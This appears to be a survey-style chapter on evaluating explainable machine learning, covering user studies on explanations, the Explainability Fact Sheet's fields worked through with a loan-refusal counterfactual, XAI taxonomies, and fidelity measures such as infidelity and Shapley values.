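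They think attention explains the difference. A person who has to predict the AI's decision must study the explanation, and naturally favours the one that takes less effort. Someone who is judging the plate can ignore the explanation and accept the AI's recommendation. Eleven more people, mostly graduate students, judged plates while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the photographs, as participants had in the simplified task. Having to talk may have made them study the explanations too, though a sample of eleven is weak evidence.

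Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had people simulate a model and use it in the same session. Their four experiments involved 3,800 participants. In the first, 1,250 people estimated New York apartment prices, most of them with help from a linear formula that used either two features or eight. Some could see the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same in every group, so any difference between the groups came from the presentation. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

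People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so by the standard of forward simulation their version was the most interpretable. Yet they followed the model no more closely than people whose eight-feature formula was hidden. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results.

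The formula probably gave people so much to read that they overlooked the bathrooms, rather than making them gullible. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suspect that forward simulation directs people's attention to the model, while catching a mistake requires them to look at the case.

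The test of whether people catch the model's mistakes used only two unusual apartments, one of them invented, and the participants were not estate agents. But the experiments were large and randomised, with hypotheses registered in advance, and they are good evidence that the same explanation can make people better at predicting a model and worse at overruling it when it is wrong. A bank that wants loan officers to catch the forest's errors shouldn't choose an explanation by its score on forward simulation.

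### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

Two studies of the same three fraud analysts suggest that results can depend on a study's details even when it tests experts doing their own job. The analysts review online purchases for a large merchant whenever a random forest gives a risk score too high for automatic approval and too low for automatic rejection. Both studies tested LIME and two other ways of listing important features, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, which are made for models built from decision trees.

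The earlier study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021), used a selection of purchases, half of them fraudulent, and measured accuracy and speed. According to *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), the model's score made the analysts faster but much less accurate. Explanations then restored much of the lost accuracy but slowed the analysts somewhat, so they appear to have helped.

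Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the study under conditions closer to the analysts' real work. They kept the true fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts pass doubtful purchases to a senior colleague. Their main measure was the revenue lost to wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would earn, instead of accuracy, which counts all errors equally. Under their assumptions, blocking a genuine $100 order costs $80 on average, because the merchant has a 50% chance of losing the sale ($50) and a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future orders are worth $300 ($30). Letting a fraudulent $100 order through costs $300, because the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge and attracts more fraud.

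The experiment had seven conditions with 500 purchases each. In two of them the analysts saw fake explanations, which listed either random features or absurd ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost (%) | Seconds per decision | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 |
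| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 |

The score alone saved the analysts nearly 30 seconds per purchase. Adding explanations to the score did not significantly improve accuracy or revenue, and the real explanations did no better than the fake ones. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter also significantly slowed the analysts down.

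LIME ranks first in the table on accuracy but last on revenue, which is possible because accuracy ignores the value of each purchase and the type of error the analyst made. These differences may be due to chance, but readers of a study that reported only accuracy could have chosen the method that lost the most money. The analysts' opinions could have misled readers too. Analysts were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME and 24% of the time with the score alone, yet they referred about as many purchases to senior colleagues in both cases.

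The result is informative because one condition showed the score alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier study that had no such condition. In it, five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' blood oxygen, either unaided or with a model and its explanations. They did better with the help, but nobody can tell whether the explanations contributed anything.

Why the two fraud studies disagree is less clear. The choice of measure can't be the whole reason, because the pattern in accuracy changed as well. The fraud rate is a plausible cause, since analysts used to seeing 15% fraud may judge badly when half the purchases are fraudulent. But Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so their results can't show which change mattered.

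Caution is also needed because only three people took part, and they met the conditions in a fixed order, so they may have learned to ignore explanations before they saw the fake ones. Neither study gave participants notes by an experienced colleague, the baseline Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for. If the model relies on the same signals as the analysts, as Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect, an explanation could have added little, and perhaps none would have helped.

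The two studies would put conflicting results for the same three methods in a single "fraud review" row of the matrix. Whoever builds the matrix would have to record the rate of fraud, the options open to the analysts and the measure of success before comparing cells. Doshi-Velez and Kim's task factors include none of these.

### Testing the parts separately

The analysts' results alone also can't show what went wrong in the fraud studies. LIME may have described the forest incorrectly, or it may have given the analysts correct information that they had no use for. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) proposes testing the parts of an explanation system separately as well as together. These parts are the algorithm that extracts information from the model, the chart or text that presents it, and the exchange through which it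 reaches a person. The algorithm needs mostly computational tests, while the presentation and the exchange need tests with people.

They compare testing explanations to testing software. Programmers test each component alone (unit tests), then groups of components (integration tests), then the whole application (system tests), and finally whether the application does what its users need (acceptance tests). For the bank's importance lists, a unit test could check that LIME's weights match how the forest responds when a feature changes. An integration test could check that the chart displays those weights correctly. A system test could check that an officer who opens a refused application gets the right list in reasonable time. The acceptance test would count the mistyped figures that officers catch.

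If the officers catch no more than before, the bank can use the separate tests to find out why. A wrong list needs a better algorithm, while a correct list that doesn't help needs a different presentation, or perhaps the officers don't need a list at all. Separate tests also keep faulty algorithms from distorting user studies. Sokol and Vogt call an explanation dangerous if it is effective but incorrect, and a wasted effort if it is correct but ineffective. Researchers who measure only how much people like or understand an explanation can't tell a dangerous one from a good one.

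One proposal is for researchers to build up a library of tested parts, which its proponents hope would save many user studies. Ante-hoc explanations would need tests only with people, because they are true to the model by construction. The apartment experiments show why those tests are still necessary, since the formula people saw was the model itself and seeing it still made them worse at catching mistakes. A new algorithm for counterfactuals would need only computational tests, on the grounds that researchers have already tested counterfactuals thoroughly with people.

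That exemption is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Sokol and Vogt warn that results with users may not carry over from one use to another, and they want user studies to have a well-defined context. They also doubt that language models could replace the participants, because each setting where people use explanations is too specific. They leave whatever depends on the combination of parts, people and setting to tests of the whole system, and they note that methods for evaluating an explanation as a conversation over several turns are still mostly missing. By their reasoning, the developers of a new counterfactual algorithm for loan refusals could skip the user study only if somebody had already run one on counterfactuals with refused applicants.

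## The fact sheet's form and the fields that describe a method

Sokol and Flach designed the Explainability Fact Sheet to record the details that distinguish one explanation method from another. A bank that wants to rely on someone else's user study needs these details to check that the study tested the method it plans to use. Two programs that both produce counterfactuals can differ in the models they work with, in whether they draw on past applications, and in whether the applicant can ask for a second answer. Of the sheet's 36 fields, nine functional ones (F1 to F9) describe what a method works on and what it explains, and ten operational ones (O1 to O10) describe how people use it. Eleven usability fields (U1 to U11) cover the explanation as the explainee sees it. Four safety fields (S1 to S4) cover leaks, misuse and reliability, and two validation fields (V1 and V2) record tests with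 and without people.

Sokol and Flach took the fields from papers in computer science and the social sciences that propose criteria for good explanations. They also read papers that introduce new methods, to see which criteria the developers had followed in practice. They say they did little more than group similar ideas that had different names. Drawing on the literature makes the list broad, but it includes properties because researchers had written about them, which doesn't prove that they matter to users. Sokol and Flach hoped to revise the list as people used it.

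Anyone who knows a method or its code can fill in a sheet, even years after the method came out. This is easier than writing a datasheet, which requires knowing how the data were collected, or describing a commercial AI service, whose details are usually trade secrets. Sokol and Flach still think the researchers who design a method and the engineers who program it are best placed to fill in its sheet. The entries are self-reported, so as a partial check they proposed an online repository where other researchers could review and correct the sheets, with version numbers so that readers notice changes.

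Each sheet, or each part of one, should also state whether it describes the theory, the code or a mixture of both. In theory, a refused applicant can ask for a different counterfactual, perhaps one that leaves her loans unchanged, but she can't if the bank's program prints only one sentence per refusal. The entry for interaction should then read "interactive" for the theory and "static" for the code. Sokol's teaching slides on the fact sheet, *Taxonomy of Explainable ML*, use three levels: the general approach, the algorithm and the implementation. For example, a guarantee of finding the smallest possible change may hold for the approach but fail for an algorithm that stops after 1,000 attempts, and for code that rounds incomes to the nearest thousand.

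### Uses and readers

The same 36 fields serve three purposes. Researchers designing a method can use them as a work sheet, to notice choices they would otherwise make by accident. Once the method exists, the completed form is a fact sheet that others can compare with those of rival methods. Inspectors can use the form as a checklist. Sokol and Flach support this last use with the example of surgical teams, who go through a list after an operation to make sure they have all their instruments back. Even experienced people make obvious mistakes under stress or when a task is repetitive, and checklists prevent most of them.

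Sokol and Flach distinguish fields that somebody can measure or answer definitively from fields that call for an argument or a user study and may have no single right answer. The comparison with surgery works better for the first kind, because an instrument is either on the tray or not. For the second kind, a checklist can confirm that the developers gave an answer, but not that the answer is right.

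In the slides, Sokol goes through the questions that three readers might have about an unnamed explanation method.

- **A researcher** wants to know how far the method's claims extend. If it works only with models that output numbers, does that include classifiers that output a probability? If it accepts only numerical features, is it all right to turn a category such as "self-employed" into a column of zeros and ones? If its developers promise that every explanation has some attractive property, does this hold for every model, and does the code keep the promise?
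- **An engineer** has to explain song recommendations to listeners. The explanations must arrive in real time. The listeners know about genre and pace but not about machine learning, so each explanation will be a snippet of text with a single piece of information, and nobody will be able to reply to it.
- **An auditor** asks whether the explanations agree with the model, whether the same person would get the same explanation tomorrow, whether anyone has tested the method on this kind of problem, and what it gives away. Suppose the bank tells a man that he would have got the loan had he been over 30, and adds that this threshold applies to people who earn more than £25,000. He now knows part of the bank's model, and he may decide to "round up" his income next time.

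The researcher's questions fall under the functional fields, and most of the engineer's fall under the operational ones. The auditor needs the other three groups of fields. Sokol and Flach also intended the sheets for regulators and certification bodies, and they hoped that even people without technical training would benefit from browsing them.

Sokol and Flach deliberately avoided the words "standard", "guidelines" and "recommendations" because they wanted people to fill in as much or as little of the fact sheet as they needed. They had no power to enforce a standard, so they left that to bodies such as the IEEE, an international association of engineers. They also feared that an enforced standard would slow research down and discourage people from using the form. Because the form is flexible, two sheets can be compared only in the fields that both developers filled in.

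### Whether the method suits the model

The loan counterfactual can serve as a test of the form. Suppose the bank's program has ten facts about each applicant and five alternative values for each fact. It changes one or two facts at a time, runs every altered application through the random forest, and reports the smallest change that turns a refusal into an acceptance. For the woman with three loans, it reports that she would have been accepted with two. Six fields help a reader decide whether such a program can work with a given model.

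| Field | Possible entries | Loan counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| F1 Problem supervision level | Supervised, semi-supervised, unsupervised, reinforcement | Supervised: the forest learned from past loans with known outcomes |
| F2 Problem type | Classification (two or more classes, with or without probabilities), regression, clustering; also ranking and collaborative filtering | Classification, with or without probabilities |
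| F5 Computational complexity | A formula for how the cost grows, or a measured time | Up to 1,175 runs of the forest per refusal |
| F6 Applicable model class | Model-agnostic, model class-specific, model-specific | Model-agnostic |
| F8 Compatible feature types | Numerical, ordinal, categorical | All three |
| F9 Caveats and assumptions | Free text | Treats the ten facts as independent; assumes the forest stays the same until she reapplies |

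The figure under F5 is the sum of 50 single changes (10 × 5) and 1,125 double ones (45 pairs of facts × 25 combinations of values). If the program could also change three facts at once, it would have to try 15,000 more applications. An engineer can tell from this that the amount of computation grows quickly. Sokol and Flach also accept a measurement, such as the average time over 1,000 explanations on a computer with stated memory. The slides only distinguish between off-line and real-time explanations in this field, which may be all the bank needs to know if it sends its refusals by post.

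The usual division for F6 has only two values, model-agnostic and model-specific. The fact sheet's middle value is for methods that work with a family of models. Suppose the bank made its decisions with the two-question tree, which accepts people who have at most two loans and an income of at least £24,000. A program could then read the counterfactual from the tree's thresholds. The woman earns enough but has one loan too many, so only the number of loans has to change. The same program could handle a list of if-then rules, which also compare facts with thresholds, but not a neural network. If its developers entered "model-specific", the bank might think it had to replace the program when it moved from a tree to rules.

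The label "model-agnostic" can also overstate the range of models a method works with. Sokol and Flach's sheet for LIME lists the method as model-agnostic under F6, but adds that the official code can explain a classifier only if it outputs probabilities.

F9 covers whatever the other functional fields leave out. The first caveat for the loan program matters if the ten facts include both the number of loans and the total debt. The program may remove a loan without lowering the debt, which describes an applicant who has paid off a loan but still owes as much as before. The forest will score this application like any other. When the woman actually pays off the loan, both facts change, and the forest's result could differ from the one the program reported.

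### What the explanation covers and where it comes from

| Field | Possible entries | Loan counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| F3 Explanation target | Data, models, predictions | A prediction |
| F4 Explanation breadth | Local, cohort, global | Local |
| F7 Relation to the predictive system | Ante-hoc, post-hoc, and mimic as a special case of post-hoc | Post-hoc |
| O5 Data and model transparency | Whether the data and the model must be understandable or can be opaque | Understandable features; the forest can be opaque |
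| O10 Provenance | The model, a data set, or both | The model |

A cohort, the middle value of F4, can be a subgroup of the data, such as applicants under 25, or a region of the model's decision space, such as every possible application with three loans and an income between £28,000 and £33,000. The woman's counterfactual is local because the program checked it only for her. To turn it into a cohort explanation, the bank could take many applications from that region, remove one loan from each and run the forest again. If the forest accepted nearly all of them, the bank could tell its branches that customers of this kind usually need to pay off one loan first. That would be more useful to a branch manager than a single case, and safer than a rule for all customers. The auditor's example is also a cohort explanation, because the age threshold of 30 applies only above a certain income.

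The mimic in F7 is a surrogate that imitates the complex model for all inputs, as the bank's small tree does. LIME's weighted sum imitates the model only around one application. A loan officer may trust the tree for one of the few applicants it gets wrong, but an officer who treats LIME's weights as a general policy may be wrong far more often.

The counterfactual fits F7 badly because the forest is the only model involved. The slides leave out the mimic and define the other two values by their source of information, which is endogenous for ante-hoc and exogenous for post-hoc. Someone following the slides could reasonably enter "ante-hoc", since the forest's prediction confirms that one loan fewer is enough. "Post-hoc" is still the better entry because a separate program finds the counterfactual, but that entry doesn't imply that the explanation contains errors from imitating the forest.

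O5 concerns what the explainee must be able to understand. Sokol and Flach contrast an explanation that mentions a room's temperature with one that mentions a squared sum of its temperature and height. The second may be just as true of the model, but it means nothing to most people. A developer whose data contain such features can list the transformations or explain with examples instead.

O10 records what an explanation draws on. A bank that groups its customers with k-means, a method that forms groups around central points, can explain the groups by describing these points, which are part of the model. If the bank instead classifies a customer by the most similar past customers and shows those customers as the explanation, the explanation relies only on data. The loan program relies on the forest but uses only its outputs.

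Suppose a second program tries only combinations of facts that occur among past applicants, so that it never suggests anything unrealistic. It may print the same sentence for the woman, but the explanation's provenance is now both the forest and the lending records. If few past applicants had two loans and an income like hers, the second program may miss the counterfactual that the first one found. If the bank corrects its records, the second program's explanations may change even though the forest hasn't. Sokol and Flach think every explanation should ideally come with a trace that lists the training cases behind the prediction and the role of the model's parameters. Neither program could produce one, because neither examines the forest's training.

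### How the explanation reaches a person

| Field | Possible entries | Loan counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| O1 Explanation family | Associations between antecedent and consequent; contrasts and differences; causal mechanisms | Contrasts and differences |
| O2 Explanatory medium | Summary in numbers, visualisation, text, formal argument, or a mixture | Text |
| O3 System interaction | Static, or interactive with or without feedback from the user | Static in this program, interactive in theory |
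| O4 Explanation domain | Original or transformed | Original: loans and pounds |
| O6 Explanation audience | Domain experts, people with general knowledge of the problem, or a lay audience | A lay audience |

The three families in O1 come from Johnson and Johnson's (1993) work on expert systems, which are programs that reason from rules supplied by specialists. LIME's list is a set of associations because it links each fact to a push towards acceptance or refusal. The counterfactual contrasts the woman with a slightly different applicant. An explanation belongs to the third family only if somebody has built a causal model of what it explains.

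The medium can limit what an explanation shows. A plot can show three dimensions, or four if it is animated, so the bank couldn't plot the forest's behaviour across all ten facts at once. Transforming the domain can help when people can't interpret the original one. For photographs, LIME uses patches instead of single pixels, and another system might describe the picture in words.

For O3, developers of an interactive system should also state whether it takes feedback from the user and whether that feedback changes the model. An applicant who asks about her income gets only another explanation, but marking a record as wrong might affect later decisions. Under O6, the developers should name the kind of expertise as well as its level. A loan officer may know no statistics, and the data scientist who built the forest may know little about lending, so an entry of just "expert" would mislead one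 of them.

### What a person may do with it

| Field | Possible entries | Loan counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| O7 Function of the explanation | Transparency, accountability, fairness | Transparency for the applicant |
| O8 Causality vs. actionability | Whether the explanation is causal, and whether it suggests an action | Actionable, not causal |
| O9 Trust vs. performance | A discussion of what the explanation costs in predictive performance | No cost: the forest is unchanged |

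A method can have more than one function. The bank could use the same program to look for unfair treatment by changing only an applicant's sex and checking whether the forest's decision changes. Sokol and Flach want developers to list the uses they intend and have validated, because a method that is harmless in one setting may do damage in another. O9 matters most for ante-hoc explanations. If the bank replaced the forest with the two-question tree, it would have to say how many more bad loans it expected to make.

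O8 is meant to stop people from reading more into an explanation than it contains. Suppose the forest has learned that applicants with a landline repay more often, because people who have lived at one address for years are more likely to have one. The program might tell a refused man that he would have been accepted with a landline. This is true of the forest, so he will get his loan if he installs one and reapplies, but he will be no more likely to repay it. If many applicants follow this advice, landlines will stop predicting repayment, and the advice will stop working once the bank retrains the forest on the new records. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that counterfactual explanations of this kind do not suffice for causation.

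An explanation can be causal, actionable, both or neither, although the title of O8 suggests a choice between the two. Sokol and Flach write on their sheet for LIME that its explanations are not causal and have no direct actionable interpretation. A causal explanation might not be actionable if it names the applicant's age, which she can't change. Treating the field as two separate questions would be clearer.

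### One method, several categories

Most surveys of explanation methods draw a diagram with a handful of categories and put each method into one, rather than describing it in nineteen or more fields. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that propose or use such taxonomies. All of them separate ante-hoc from post-hoc explanation in some form, and most distinguish model-agnostic from model-specific methods and local from global explanations. Speith also found four ways of building a taxonomy.

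| Approach | Basis | Typical categories | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functioning-based | How the method gets information from the model | Small changes to the input, use of the model's structure, changes to its architecture, combinations of other explanations | People who develop new methods |
| Result-based | What the method produces | Feature importance, surrogate models, examples | People who need a method for an application |
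| Conceptual | Several separate questions | Stage, scope, applicability, type of problem, output format | People who want a solid overview of the field |
| Mixed | A tree that combines the others | Simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation, local explanation | Newcomers |

The last column gives Speith's recommendations, though the one for newcomers is odd, since he also warns that mixed taxonomies need caution. Their diagrams show the four categories side by side, as if a method could belong to only one. LIME plausibly belongs to all four because it fits a simpler model, reports which features mattered, draws a chart and covers a single prediction. Some mixed taxonomies also leave no place for visual or local explanations among the model-specific methods. Speith sees no basis for this, because gradient-based methods for neural networks often explain one output and can do so with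 a heat map.

A newcomer who consults several taxonomies will find the same method in different places. Speith's examples include these:

- **LIME** appears as a surrogate model, as explanation by simplification and as feature importance.
- **Counterfactual explanations** are local explanations in one taxonomy and example-based ones in another.
- **TCAV**, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user matters to a class, is a concept model in one and a meta-explanation, an explanation built from other explanations, in another.
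- **DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients** both score the input features of a neural network. McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT as based on perturbing the input and Integrated Gradients as based on gradients. Samek and Müller have them the other way round, with Integrated Gradients under perturbation and DeepLIFT under the use of the model's structure.

Part of the confusion over LIME is only about words, since "explanation by simplification" means using a surrogate model. The taxonomies disagree about counterfactuals because they classify them by different properties. "Local" describes how much the explanation covers, and "example-based" describes its form. The woman's counterfactual is both, but a diagram that allows one place per method can show only one. The fact sheet records both, with "local" under F4 and the form of the explanation under O1. It also separates LIME's labels, with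 the surrogate under F7, feature importance under O1 and the chart under O2.

The dispute over DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients is about how the two methods work, and separate fields don't settle it. Both methods explain a prediction by comparing the input with a reference input, and both need access to the network's internals, which is probably why either label can seem right for either method. Paterakis and colleagues group Integrated Gradients with the gradient methods and DeepLIFT with those that trace the output back through the network, so they agree with each earlier taxonomy about one of the two methods. On a fact sheet, the two would have nearly identical entries under F6 and O10. The disagreement would disappear only because no field records the mechanism in enough detail to tell the methods apart.

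Speith also objects that separate fields lose the overview people want from a taxonomy, because it is hard to keep track of more than 30 attributes. He grants in a footnote that Sokol and Flach offer a list of attributes rather than a taxonomy of methods, although they use the word "taxonomy" themselves. The bank's engineer could compare the sheets for LIME and the counterfactual program and find a dozen differences, but couldn't tell from the sheets which ones matter for refusal letters. Several fields overlap. Scope comes up under F4 and again among the usability fields, and the audience affects at least four other entries. Sokol and Flach defend the repetition by arguing that engineers and explainees look at the same property from different sides, and that the form has to suit transparent models as well as separate explanation methods.

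Speith suggests a compromise with fewer dimensions. He starts from the conceptual approach, adds one dimension each for functioning, result and output format, and lets a method have several values in the same dimension. He would pair this taxonomy with a searchable database of methods and a decision tree of questions that leads people to a suitable method. He thinks the fact sheets already come close to such a database. His taxonomy doesn't end the disagreement over counterfactuals, because he puts their result under feature relevance, a third category after "local" and "example-based".

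### Values that change their meaning

The entries within a field can also be confusing, because authors define the same words differently. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) analysed more than 70 surveys and merged their terms into one tree. Its three main branches are the problem to be explained, the "explanator" that produces the explanation, and the metrics for judging the result. They illustrate the tree with more than 50 methods and call it complete with respect to the literature they found, but several of its values differ from those on the fact sheet.

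Schwalbe and Finzel call an explanation local if it holds in the neighbourhood of one input or a group of inputs. The bank's statement about customers with three loans and incomes around £30,000 would therefore be local. Paterakis and colleagues write that global methods can explain subgroups of a dataset, so the same statement could count as global in their taxonomy. Sokol and Flach would call it a cohort explanation. A reader who finds only "local" or "global" in a paper can't tell whether the explanation covers one customer, a few hundred or all of them.

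"Model-specific" has a similar problem. In F6 it describes how many kinds of model a method works with. Schwalbe and Finzel use it for methods that need access to the model's internals, and their middle value, "hybrid", is for methods that need some intermediate outputs but not the full architecture. Their example is DeepRED, which extracts rules from a neural network layer by layer. On the fact sheet, the range of models belongs under F6 and the use of internals under O10. A buyer may need to know both. A bank that rents its model from a supplier may have no access to the internals, in which case it can't use a method that needs them, even if the method works with every kind of neural network.

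The mimic has no category of its own in Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy. They distinguish helper models that fully imitate the original from those that approximate only some aspect of it, but they find the two "often hard to differentiate" and call both surrogates. The bank's small tree and LIME's weighted sum are easy to tell apart, but a tree that imitates the forest only for applicants under 25 would be harder to classify, and a developer would have to explain the F7 entry in a sentence.

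Paterakis and colleagues followed these earlier efforts and cite Speith on misleading names. Their framework covers the whole process of building a model, from the data to how results reach the user, and includes a bank of 112 questions people might ask during that process. If a user wants to know which small, plausible changes would lead to a different prediction, the framework refers them to counterfactuals. Users therefore don't need to know the technical terms. This approach resembles the decision tree Speith proposed.

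The categories behind the questions still overlap. Post-hoc methods fall into "example-based", "local scope" and "global scope", so a counterfactual, which is both local and example-based, fits two categories but can go in only one. Paterakis and colleagues put it under "example-based". Anchors, the method that looks for a few decisive facts, appears under "local scope" in their overview of the questions but under "example-based" in their table of methods. On a fact sheet, its developers could enter "local" under F4 and describe its if-then rules under O1 without having to choose between categories.

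## The fields that can be measured: soundness, completeness, invariance and parsimony

Developers can fill in most of the functional and operational fields by choosing a word, such as "local" or "post-hoc", but soundness (U1), completeness (U2), invariance (S3) and parsimony (U11) can be given as numbers. These numbers can be hard to compare because each field has several competing formulas, and two formulas with the same name can rank the same explanations in opposite order. Sokol and Flach define the fields in words and suggest measures for some of them.

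| Field | What it covers | Suggested measure |
|---|---|---|
| U1 Soundness | How truthful the explanation is about the model | A performance score between the outputs of the model and of the explanation, such as average rank correlation |
| U2 Completeness | How far the explanation holds beyond its own case | Its correctness for similar cases, and the share of all cases to which it applies |
| S3 Invariance: consistency | Whether similar cases, or retrained models, get similar explanations | None |
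| S3 Invariance: stability | Whether repeated runs on the same input agree | Variance over several runs |
| U11 Parsimony | Whether the explanation leaves out what the explainee doesn't need | For counterfactuals, the number of conditions |

### Soundness of a surrogate

U1 doesn't apply to ante-hoc explanations, which come from the model itself. A surrogate makes predictions of its own, so researchers can compare them with the model's:

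surrogate error = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*))

Here *f* is the model, *g* is the surrogate, and the sum runs over *n* cases *x*. *L* is a loss, which measures how much the two outputs differ. If *L* is 0 when the bank's forest and its small tree agree and 1 when they don't, the tree's error is 0.08, because they agree on 92 applications in 100. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) collected formulas for the properties of explanations in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, and they point out that this one compares two functions and isn't specific to explanations.

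The choice of loss matters. Rank correlation only measures whether the two models rank the applicants in the same order. Suppose the forest scores three applicants 0.41, 0.62 and 0.80, and a surrogate scores them 0.20, 0.31 and 0.40. The rank correlation is perfect, but at the bank's threshold of 0.5 the surrogate refuses two people whom the forest accepts.

The choice of cases matters just as much. For LIME, Sokol and Flach recommend measuring error separately around the explained case, around the nearest point where the model's decision changes, and over the whole dataset. An average can also hide low agreement in one group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants are 25 or older, and the tree agrees with the forest on 850 of them but on only 70 of the 100 younger ones. Agreement is 92% overall, but 94% for the older group and 70% for the younger. Subhash and colleagues use "homogeneity" to mean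 that a property has the same value across groups. The fact sheet has no field for it, though a developer could report both groups' figures under U1.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the surrogate reaches its answers in the same way as the model. If the people with more than two loans were the same people who rented their homes, a tree that split on renting would match the forest as well as one that split on loans.

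### Soundness of a list of weights

Many methods produce a list of weights with no surrogate behind it, so there are no predictions to compare. Researchers instead replace some of the facts in the input with baseline values and see how the model's output changes. Subhash and colleagues take two common formulas from work by DeYoung and colleagues:

comprehensiveness = |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without its top features)|

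insufficiency = |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with only its top features)|

The top features are those with the highest weights, up to a chosen proportion *s* of all features. "Without" means that these features take their baseline values and the others keep their own. "With only" means the reverse. High comprehensiveness shows that the top features matter to the model, and low insufficiency shows that they are nearly enough to produce its output.

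The bank has ten facts about the woman with three loans, and LIME's list puts active loans at the top. Suppose *s* is one tenth and the baseline is a typical accepted applicant with one loan. Giving the woman one loan raises her score from 0.41 to 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.14. Giving the typical applicant three loans lowers their score to 0.47, so insufficiency is 0.06. If the baseline were instead a typical refused applicant, who also has three loans, the comprehensiveness of the same list would be zero. Subhash and colleagues stress that the baseline strongly affects all such measures. The proportion *s* is also somewhat arbitrary, so some researchers average over several values.

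Which of the two formulas matters more depends on the explainee. A loan applicant may waste effort on an irrelevant feature, so she needs the listed features to be relevant. Subhash and colleagues contrast her with a scientist studying protein interactions, who can discard an irrelevant feature but may never find out about one the explanation omits.

Infidelity, a formula from Yeh and colleagues, takes the size of the weights into account as well as their order:

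infidelity = average of [(*x* − *x*′) · *E* − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′))]²

Here *x*′ is an altered copy of the case and *E* is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying the change in each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The formula compares the change that the weights predict with the change that actually occurs. (Subhash and colleagues print *x*′ − *x* in the first term, which reverses the sign, so even a perfect explanation of a linear model would get a bad score.) Subhash and colleagues add that LIME's explanations are optimal by this measure. A good score for LIME is therefore weak evidence of quality if the testers alter the case the same way LIME does.

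Another approach is to compare an explanation with a known right answer, which may come from synthetic data or from people who marked the parts of an input they considered relevant. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews measures that need no human participants and cites 119 references for this group, by far the most of any. Dembinsky and colleagues count the approach towards fidelity but warn that human markings tend to measure plausibility instead. In the newsgroup example, people would mark words about religion, so a truthful list with "Posting" and "Host" near the top would get a low score even though the fault is in the classifier.

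### Two explanations of a maximum

The formulas can conflict even on a tiny model, such as one that outputs the larger of two numbers, *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = max(*x*₁, *x*₂). If the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a popular way to divide this rise between the features. Each value is a feature's average contribution across every possible order of adding the features. If *x*₁ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and *x*₂ adds nothing. If *x*₂ comes first, the reverse happens. Each feature therefore gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. We can compare this explanation with one that gives both features a weight of 0.

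- **Sum test:** do the weights add up to the total change in output? The change is *f*(1, 1) − *f*(0, 0) = 1. The weights 0.5 and 0.5 pass, while 0 and 0 fail.
- **Single-removal test:** does each weight equal the change when that feature alone returns to its baseline? The change is *f*(1, 1) − *f*(0, 1) = 0, and it is also 0 for the other feature. The weights 0 and 0 pass, while 0.5 and 0.5 fail.

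Researchers use both ideas to measure faithfulness, but here the two measures rank the explanations in opposite order. They disagree because either feature is enough for an output of 1 and neither is necessary. A list with one number per feature can't express this, though it is easy to say in a sentence.

Other measures have the same difficulty. If we take one of the two features as the top half, removing it doesn't change the output, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible value. Keeping only that feature also preserves the output, so insufficiency is 0, the best possible value. Arya and colleagues propose correlating each feature's weight with the model's output after that feature is removed. Here both outputs are 1, so the correlation is undefined.

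Measuring infidelity does yield an answer, but the answer depends on how one alters the input. The table shows squared errors for the two explanations and for a third that weights each feature by ⅓.

| Altered input | Actual drop in output | Weights 0.5, 0.5 | Weights 0, 0 | Weights ⅓, ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.11 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.11 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
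| Average | | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

The Shapley values score better than the zeros when all three altered inputs are equally common, but worse when both features are removed together in fewer than one altered input in five. The best possible weights for equally common inputs are ⅓ and ⅓, which fail both the sum test and the single-removal test.

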